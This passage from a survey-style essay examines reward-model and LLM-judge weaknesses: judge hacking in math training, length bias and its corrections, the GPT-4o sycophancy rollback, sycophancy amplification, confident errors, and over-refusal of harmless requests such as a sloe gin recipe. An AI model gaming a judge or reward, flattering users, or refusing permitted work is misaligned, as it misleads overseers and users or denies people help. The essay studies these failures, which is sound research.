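*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that empty openers such as "Solution" can win approval even from strong judges, including models that researchers often treat as a gold standard. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may resemble one another, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want. Both limitations probably make the safe region look larger than it is, although the small size of their proxies has the opposite effect.

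An experiment in mathematics avoids this difficulty because anyone can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps. For the last row, Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's acceptance.

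| Source of the reward | Judge accepts | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | no judge | 61% → 65% |

There was no clear initial rise here. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, which is close to the margin of error. The control, which was rewarded for correct answers, gained 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so this model could improve, but training on the judges' verdicts didn't produce that improvement. For an even smaller model, neither kind of reward brought a detectable gain.

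The accepted solutions that contained mistakes were often fluent. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which Randy, Peter and Quincy draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step is right except the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

Within each family of models, the larger judge accepted fewer new mistakes, which supports the finding that better judges move the limit. But size wasn't the only factor. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted by anywhere from 37% to 85% of the largest possible increase. These results show that a safe region of useful size isn't guaranteed, because training may be able to exploit a judge's errors from the first step. Wang notes that they differ from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

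### A region of real gains or the end of the scale

The curve is encouraging for the hopeful view. The gold score rises before it falls, most of the gain comes early, and the peak comes after more optimisation when developers use larger reward models, more data and cautious ways of combining scores. A request for a 9 only requires that the real gains extend that far. On this view, the downturn is a practical problem that developers can solve by stopping in time and building a better learned score.

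Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still conclude that the learned scale has an end, past which optimising the score further lowers quality. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the fall in quality under heavy optimisation "a structural guarantee". They cite Khalaf and colleagues, who found that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses. On this reading, a better reward model only moves the point where the decline begins. As in the earlier example of answer length, one cannot tell from the score alone that this point has been reached.

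"Guarantee" is too strong as a general claim. The proof about light-tailed errors described earlier gives conditions under which quality never turns down, and Coste and colleagues saw no downturn with cautious ensembles in the range they could test. The fitted formulas predict an eventual fall whenever β is above zero, but they summarise data from a limited range and do not prove what happens beyond it.

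The sceptics' point about the missing signal is harder to answer. Without a gold score, a developer has to guess where the peak is or pay people to check samples during training. These checks work only for answers that people can judge.

The hopeful reading also requires that gains below the peak carry a model beyond its best examples. In the worked case, the gold score peaks at the best of 147 samples. The 90,000 pairs used to train each proxy contained 180,000 responses by the same language model. About 1,200 of these should be at least as good as the best of 147 responses to the same prompt. So at its peak, best-of-n makes the model's ordinary answers more like good answers already in the training data. Reinforcement learning can reach responses that the original model would almost never write, and its gold score peaked higher, but an average gold score doesn't show whether any response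 was better than the best one in the data.

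## Test case: response length

Response length is a convenient feature for testing what a learned score measures because a program can count words exactly, which it can't do for a quality like insight. Longer responses are often better for good reasons, such as including a drug's side effects. A model can keep writing almost indefinitely, so training can push length far beyond the training range. If a score depends too heavily on length, researchers can detect this, try to correct it, and see what remains.

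*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three collections of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote a good and a bad reply to the same message under different instructions. Always picking the longer response would match the preferences 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Length was therefore a weak predictor of which response was preferred.

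### A reward for nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each collection, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write responses that scored higher. Its responses also became much longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, they sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared scores before and after training within each band. Suppose training raises the average score from 1 to 2 and the average length from 100 to 200 tokens, but 200-token responses already scored 1.9 before training. Then only about 0.1 of the gain came from something other than length.

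They also tried replacing the learned score with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For WebGPT, the target was 156 tokens. A response of that length earned a reward of 1, and a response of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows win rates against the model before reinforcement learning. In each setting, a panel of 12 automated annotators built on OpenAI models judged responses to 500 prompts.

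| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training on the learned score | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned score | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight responses from the original model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The share of the gain not due to length may be higher for Stack partly because its answers were already close to the length limit, which left little to gain by writing more. For WebGPT, few responses before and after training had similar lengths, so the researchers repeated the run with a stronger KL penalty. The share rose to 15.1%, which is still small. This method counts any useful content in the extra words as length, so it may overstate how much of the gain was empty.

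The length formula did about as well as the learned score, since differences of one or two points could easily be chance with 500 prompts. The reward model's 58% win rate therefore can't show that it learned anything more than length, because a formula that ignores content achieved nearly the same. The result also casts doubt on the evaluators. The annotators may have favoured longer answers regardless of quality, in which case both win rates exaggerate the improvement. Otherwise, moderately longer answers must really have been better, which is plausible when the original answers were so short.

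But length alone didn't determine which response the annotators chose. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without a KL penalty, training on the formula produced answers that averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model has to fill the extra space with description. If so, part of the improvement came from what the original model had learned about writing a normal answer.

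The reward models did learn more than length. They picked the preferred response 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time in the three settings, roughly 6 to 17 points better than always picking the longer one. But length was the easiest thing for them to learn. They barely distinguished the two responses in most training pairs, and when they strongly favoured one, it was mostly the longer one, even when that was the wrong choice.

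### Taking length out of a win rate

In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the test was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when it was told to be concise, and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

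Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction)

The "model" term represents how good the model is in general, and the "instruction" term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term is the effect of length, and φ sets its size for each model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for only a little more than a large one. Setting the middle term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

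Suppose φ is 0.8 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. The formula gives it a win rate of 65%, or 68% if its answers are two standard deviations longer. Setting the length term to zero makes both win rates 50%.

After this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model had win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Agreement with the Arena doesn't prove that the corrected win rate measures quality, because Arena voters may also favour longer answers.

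The method makes three assumptions that can fail:

- Length has the same effect on every instruction for a given model. In practice, a longer answer may help someone who wants a travel plan and annoy someone who wants to know the capital of France.
- Each model has written both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has to guess how it would do with shorter ones.
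- Any benefit that comes through length should be removed. If a model's longer answers win because they include a necessary warning, the regression may attribute the benefit to length and subtract it.

Dubois and colleagues also had to prevent a new form of manipulation. A developer could truncate the answers a model does badly on, so that the regression would attribute the losses to their short length and raise the model's corrected win rate. They limited the size of the length coefficient, φ, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first.

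### Taking length out of the score

Correcting a test for length does not change the reward used in training. The simplest way to change that reward is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average response from 94 to 72 tokens, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the model trained without it.

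Changing the data instead gave them one much better result. They removed examples until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting model wrote only 148 tokens on average, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and beat the ordinarily trained model in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Balancing also throws away data, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

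**Making scores independent of length.** Ideally, a reward model would give the same score to two responses that differ only in length. Such pairs are hard to produce, because cutting a response from 100 words to 50 usually changes what it says. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore used a weaker condition from the theory of causation, that scores be statistically independent of length. They sorted responses into bins by length, measured how much the distribution of scores differed between each pair of bins, and added a multiple of these differences to the reward model's training penalty.

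Requiring scores to be fully independent of length can hide real differences in quality. Even if long answers in the data are better on average, a typical long answer must score the same as a typical short one. A second version of the method compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher on average if they are preferred more often.

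In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both versions generally led to higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a flat length penalty. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. When the researchers used the same method to stop a classifier of film reviews from relying on topics such as music, the first version raised its average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 88%, while the second lowered it to 58%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition, since a score can be independent of length and still change when someone pads a particular answer.

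In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how the score changes with length, rather than assuming that it rises in a straight line, as using a flat penalty does. They first trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from response length alone. They then continued training the reward model on people's preferences, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. They alternated between training the two networks every eight steps, so that the second could keep detecting whatever dependence on length remained.

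The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some places fell slightly. This explains why a constant per-token penalty works poorly. Suppose the score rises by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stays level. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens corrects the first part, but it puts a 300-token answer 2 points below an equally good 100-token answer. A smaller penalty leaves some of the length bias among short answers.

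Because the curve flattens, length is also a less extreme case than the earlier worked example, in which a straight-line score kept rising long after quality had peaked. However, the fitted curve describes only existing responses, so it can't show how the score behaves for the much longer ones an optimised model might write.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred response when that response was the longer of the two and when it was the shorter. The last two columns are for the best of eight responses. GPT-4 was the judge, and the length-controlled win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

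| Language model and reward | Longer one preferred | Shorter one preferred | Controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Gemma2-9B, flat penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
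| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

On pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, the ordinary Gemma reward model did slightly worse than chance. Fitting the curve raised its accuracy on those pairs by 19 points and lowered it by 12 points on pairs where people had preferred the longer response. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues think the ordinary model had used a shortcut to get those 12 points, which is probably true of most of them. But they also note that people often want detail, so the best score may depend partly on length. Their main measure of success also depends on the assumptions behind the length-controlled win rate.

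### Reward models and judges in 2026

Developers have known for years that reward models can be biased toward longer answers, but recent models are often biased toward shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a right one. The short versions averaged 171 words and the long versions 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version it sees.

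All five showed some bias. An older DeBERTa-based model did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but usually picked the right answer when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the right answer was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

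They then measured the average difference in each reward model's internal activity between long and short correct answers, and removed that direction from the activity before the model calculated its score. This greatly reduced the length bias in both kinds of model. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on a separate set of responses fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, they were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before. Removing the length direction barely changed accuracy on these tests, which is good evidence that the scores reflected more than length.

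Measurements of language models used as judges conflict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, with nothing to make it better. The measure is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Difference in verdicts, out of 50 | Preference for the longer answer |
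|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +22 | +0.44 |

The figure for Claude is a difference of only six verdicts, so it may be due to chance. On 25 other pairs, where Soumik cut the end off one answer, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Judges can therefore recognise missing content and still differ widely in how they react to padding.

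*Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. According to the paper, this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length, and may not apply elsewhere.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out that a test that pads only the worse of two answers can detect a judge that rewards padding but miss one that penalises it, because that judge will still pick the better answer. When they tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they told them to ignore length and added a second test that padded the better answer. A judge that penalised long answers, as several newer reward models do, could pass the first test and fail the second. Some of its changed verdicts might still be right,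 because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one's main advantage was clarity, which padding can reduce.

Judges don't always prefer longer reasoning. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared 600 pairs of reasoning traces that averaged about 10,000 characters, and the longer trace won less than half the time. Fluency may be a bigger problem than length. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers when fluent reasoning came with them, and that convincing reasoning sometimes misled strong judges too.

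### What happens to the pressure on length

A reward model can look corrected on a test and still cause problems in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the newer reward models and a flat length penalty. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest setting reduced average response length from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the share of trivia questions it answered correctly in its own words fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

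Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training pressure moved from length to another feature that the reward model favoured. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without them. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy, some of which may have come from forcing the model to write less.

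They also retested a published correction that adjusts scores using the relation between score and length. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models tended to give shorter responses higher scores after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one.

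Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the pressure elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on what the model writes after training, and those responses aren't in the test. Researchers can tell the cases apart by training models with and without the correction, then measuring true quality and the other unwanted features in their responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported all the necessary measurements.

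### Whether anything is left without length

A defender of the hopeful view can argue that if a score still works after researchers remove the effect of length, the learned scale was never just length. The evidence supports this. The reward models of 2023 already beat the rule of picking the longer response, and newer ones lost less than one point of accuracy on a general test when Fein and colleagues removed the effect of length. On Stack, training on data balanced for length produced a model that won more often with shorter responses. WebGPT is the main exception, because balancing the data left almost no useful score there.

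A sceptic can reply that length is only the feature that everyone thought to check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures bias towards extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, using a separate count for each. If researchers have to find and remove each feature separately, they haven't isolated quality and can't know what else still affects the score. Evidence also supports the sceptic, since attempts to remove length bias have left some reward models biased against longer responses, and in one experiment optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence.

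These two conclusions are compatible, but the second matters more to someone who asks for a 9, because the shift to confidence appeared when training pushed a model towards higher scores. Most evidence that a usable score remains comes from ranking responses of ordinary quality. On balance, the evidence favours the sceptic's claim that nobody has isolated the scale, although the clearest demonstration used only one small language model and one reward model.

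A general remedy is possible in principle, so researchers may not have to keep removing features forever. Singhal and colleagues also tried adding training pairs in which even a poor answer to the question was ranked above a good answer to a different question. These pairs didn't target length, but they lowered its correlation with the score in all three settings, from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, without reducing accuracy. The models trained on these scores did better than usual on Stack, about the same on WebGPT and worse on RLCD, so the method wasn't reliable enough to replace checking for each feature.

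## Test cases: agreement, formatting, confidence and caution

Agreement, neat formatting, confidence and caution often accompany good answers, as length does, but each makes answers worse when a model overdoes it. A model may overdo a feature because it misinterpreted people's ratings, or because it learned accurately from mistaken ratings. A reward model that predicted people's ratings more accurately would correct the first kind of error but could make the second worse.

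### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

Agreeing with someone who is right is usually part of a good answer. Agreement becomes sycophancy when a model endorses mistakes or bad ideas to please the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answer.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

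OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

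Changing the weight given to each training signal can reverse the direction of training, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 3. The answer loses 1.5 points if the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, but gains half a point if the two have equal weight.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial measured thumbs-up, thumbs-down and similar preferences, which were much the same as what the new signal rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

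On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

Newer models seem to do better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also mentioned "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that some of the correction may have gone too far.

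### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the exact connection between ratings and sycophancy in a simple case. Suppose a user states a false belief and, 73% of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices will score the endorsement one point higher.

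Suppose also that the original model endorses the belief 20% of the time. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1 will raise that to 40%. A penalty of 0.5 will result in 65%, and a penalty of 0.25 in 93%. A model that starts out sure of the right answer, endorsing the belief only once in a thousand answers, is much safer. Even with the weakest of these penalties, training raises its rate to only about 5%.

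Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward model scoring it higher on average, because the learned gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices. For example, raters might compare one correction with ten endorsements, preferring each of nine endorsements to the correction 60% of the time but the tenth, which is very bad, only 1% of the time. Endorsements would win 54% of these comparisons overall, but the reward model would give them a slightly lower average score than the correction.

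To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the model less truthful on those questions, because it selected endorsements more often, and more truthful on the others.

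Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences, not from a failure of the reward model. They trace the gap to the raters in their proofs, but their main results assume a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences with little or no error. In their experiment, they scored answers with existing reward models and did not compare the scores with raters' choices, so some of the gap may come from the models' errors. However, they cite separate evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities.

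Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate the answers to their own questions. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

A numbered list suits a recipe, and people who know a subject tend to use its technical terms, so in ordinary data it is hard to tell whether a reward model gives high scores for these features or for the content that comes with them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two with counterfactual pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature.

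The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models.

The reward models chose the version with more list-like structure 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The reward models chose vague answers, which touch on many points without saying much about any, about 61% of the time, and their choice differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs.

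The reward models' training data helps explain the difference. When only one of two responses contained a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only thing that differed. Its slight advantage in the training data probably came from the expertise that accompanied it, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon as well. Part of the gap may also exist because the rewriting prompt asked for language suited to a technical audience, while the judges were crowdworkers.

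A preference for lists is less clearly a mistake, since people share it. The trouble may come from repetition, because a reader who prefers the list in a single comparison can still tire of a model that turns every argument into bullet points, which lose the connections between points. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test bold type separately, but they cite earlier work that found preferences for lists, emojis and similar markers easily grow stronger during training.

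### Confident mistakes

Confidence is a reasonable clue to accuracy because people who know a subject usually sound more certain than people who are guessing, but it is a poor clue when a model can sound confident on request. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

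| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the differences down their column could partly be due to chance. But the gap between the two groups in the last row is far too large to be explained by chance. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

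Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may sound more assured. But factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did, so training a model on such ratings would reward sounding sure more than being right.

There is some evidence that training on ratings has this effect. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. The length penalty described in the previous section had a similar effect, so reward models, as well as people, can push a model towards confidence.

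### Refusals of harmless requests

A good assistant refuses to help with a poisoning and mentions the risks of a dangerous drug. Developers therefore reward caution, and models sometimes extend it to harmless requests. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, a liqueur of gin, sugar and berries, it warned that this might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, and it gave no recipe. The model did have the information, and changing the tone of the instructions was enough to get it. When told to answer authoritatively, it began to list the ingredients. Its standing instructions to avoid harmful or illegal content probably also contributed to the refusal.

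Ordinary raters are unlikely to be the cause of over-refusal. Hosking and colleagues examined ten kinds of error, and refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating the most. Over-refusal more likely comes from separate safety training. If that training contains many requests about making dangerous substances at home, with refusal correctly marked as the best response, a model may learn to refuse anything that sounds similar.

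Refusal rates on harmless requests still vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, 12 of which it classed as benign. It ran each benign prompt five times, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. On the full set, which also includes prompts not classed as benign, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time. But when the researchers framed the same set differently, Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

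These figures come from a small set of prompts in biology, one of the most sensitive fields. A developer may accept many needless refusals there to avoid one disastrous answer, and in that case the refusals don't show that the model misjudges quality. Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal, so a model that refuses almost none of them isn't clearly better.

In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related programming much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more of the harmless ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 refused benign requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model while still responding safely to harmful ones, so a model can become better at telling the two apart. However, in some conversations about reducing harm, its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

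### Mistakes by raters and mistakes by models

Models got the four features wrong for different reasons. In a rater error, people reward the wrong thing and the model learns it. In a generalisation error, the ratings are sound but the model learns the wrong rule from them. Comparing people's judgements of a single feature with a model's helps to tell these errors apart.

| Feature | What people did | What models did | Likely source of the error |
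|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Chose the more agreeable version about half the time | Reward models chose it slightly less often, AI judges 75% to 85% of the time | Raters, and generalisation in the AI judges |
| Lists | Chose them about 90% of the time | Reward models did the same | Raters, if it is an error |
| Jargon | Chose it 21% of the time | Reward models chose it 48% of the time | Generalisation |
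| Confidence | Missed most factual errors in assertive answers | One model trained on ratings sounded more assertive than its quality justified | Raters |
| Caution | Marked refusals down heavily | Some refused most harmless biology prompts | Generalisation, or a deliberate policy |

The AI judges in the first row are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on the same pairs. The agreeable versions validated the user's opinion without being excessive, so people's indifference to them doesn't show how people would react to a false statement of fact.

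Learning raters' preferences more faithfully can remove a generalisation error. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the more accurate answer also contains more jargon in 95 of 100 pairs. A score based only on jargon ranks 95 pairs correctly and five incorrectly, so a larger reward model or more data should eventually correct it. If the two features coincided in every pair, like the coin and the right-hand end of each level in CoinRun, developers would have to add a few pairs in which they did not.

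When the raters are wrong, the same improvements make things worse, because the score that best fits the ratings includes the raters' mistake, as in the earlier example of the tired graders. A larger reward model will learn the raters' weakness for flattery more exactly, including which kinds work on which questions. Asking for a 9 would then produce an answer that raters would love but that might be wrong.

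People who trust a confident tone all err in the same direction, which limits what the experiments on maximising a learned score can show. Every label in the experiments by Gao and colleagues matched the gold score, so their finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation applies only to errors in generalising from correct labels. Coste and colleagues added wrong labels, but at random rather than in one direction.

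Standard quality checks also work better against random mistakes than against shared ones. Developers often discard ratings on which raters disagree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which checks for agreement won't remove. In the first round of their study, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect, and called it good. When they later compared crowdworkers' ratings with their own checks, they found that crowdworkers can still miss many errors.

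*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons can't capture the difference between a better answer and a more agreeable one. This argument is convincing for more ratings of the same kind, but not for every kind of rating. An independent rater with an hour to check the facts might well choose the correction over the more agreeable answer. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-rewarded annotators for this reason. OpenAI also learned from two days of ordinary use about the sycophancy that the trial of GPT-4o had missed.

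Someone with the hopeful view could again suggest that a model can learn which way people's verdicts move when they reflect. To use this in preference training, developers would need some checked ratings, because ordinary ratings don't reward a model for doing better than the rater.

### What counterfactual training data achieved

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response showed much of a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response over the altered one, which gave it examples of the feature appearing in the worse response. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs.

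The table shows the percentage-point change in how often reward models chose the version with more of the feature and in how often they disagreed with the human majority.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The method did best on vagueness and jargon, where the reward models had differed most from people, as one would expect if it corrects generalisation errors. Only these two reductions in disagreement are clearly larger than chance. The reward models already favoured lists and agreement no more than people did, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say the extra training overcorrected them. Average scores on the general test RewardBench hardly changed.

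The measure itself is a problem in the case of agreement because it treats the human majority as correct. If people are too fond of agreement, a reward model that became less sycophantic would count as worse. Counterfactual data can correct a rater error only if the researchers overrule the raters and have other evidence that they are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. In the earlier example, where endorsements scored one point too high, the penalty would be one point. They prove that this changes the trained model less than any other way of meeting that condition, but they have not tested it. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. If the detector makes mistakes, training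 may teach the model to exploit them.

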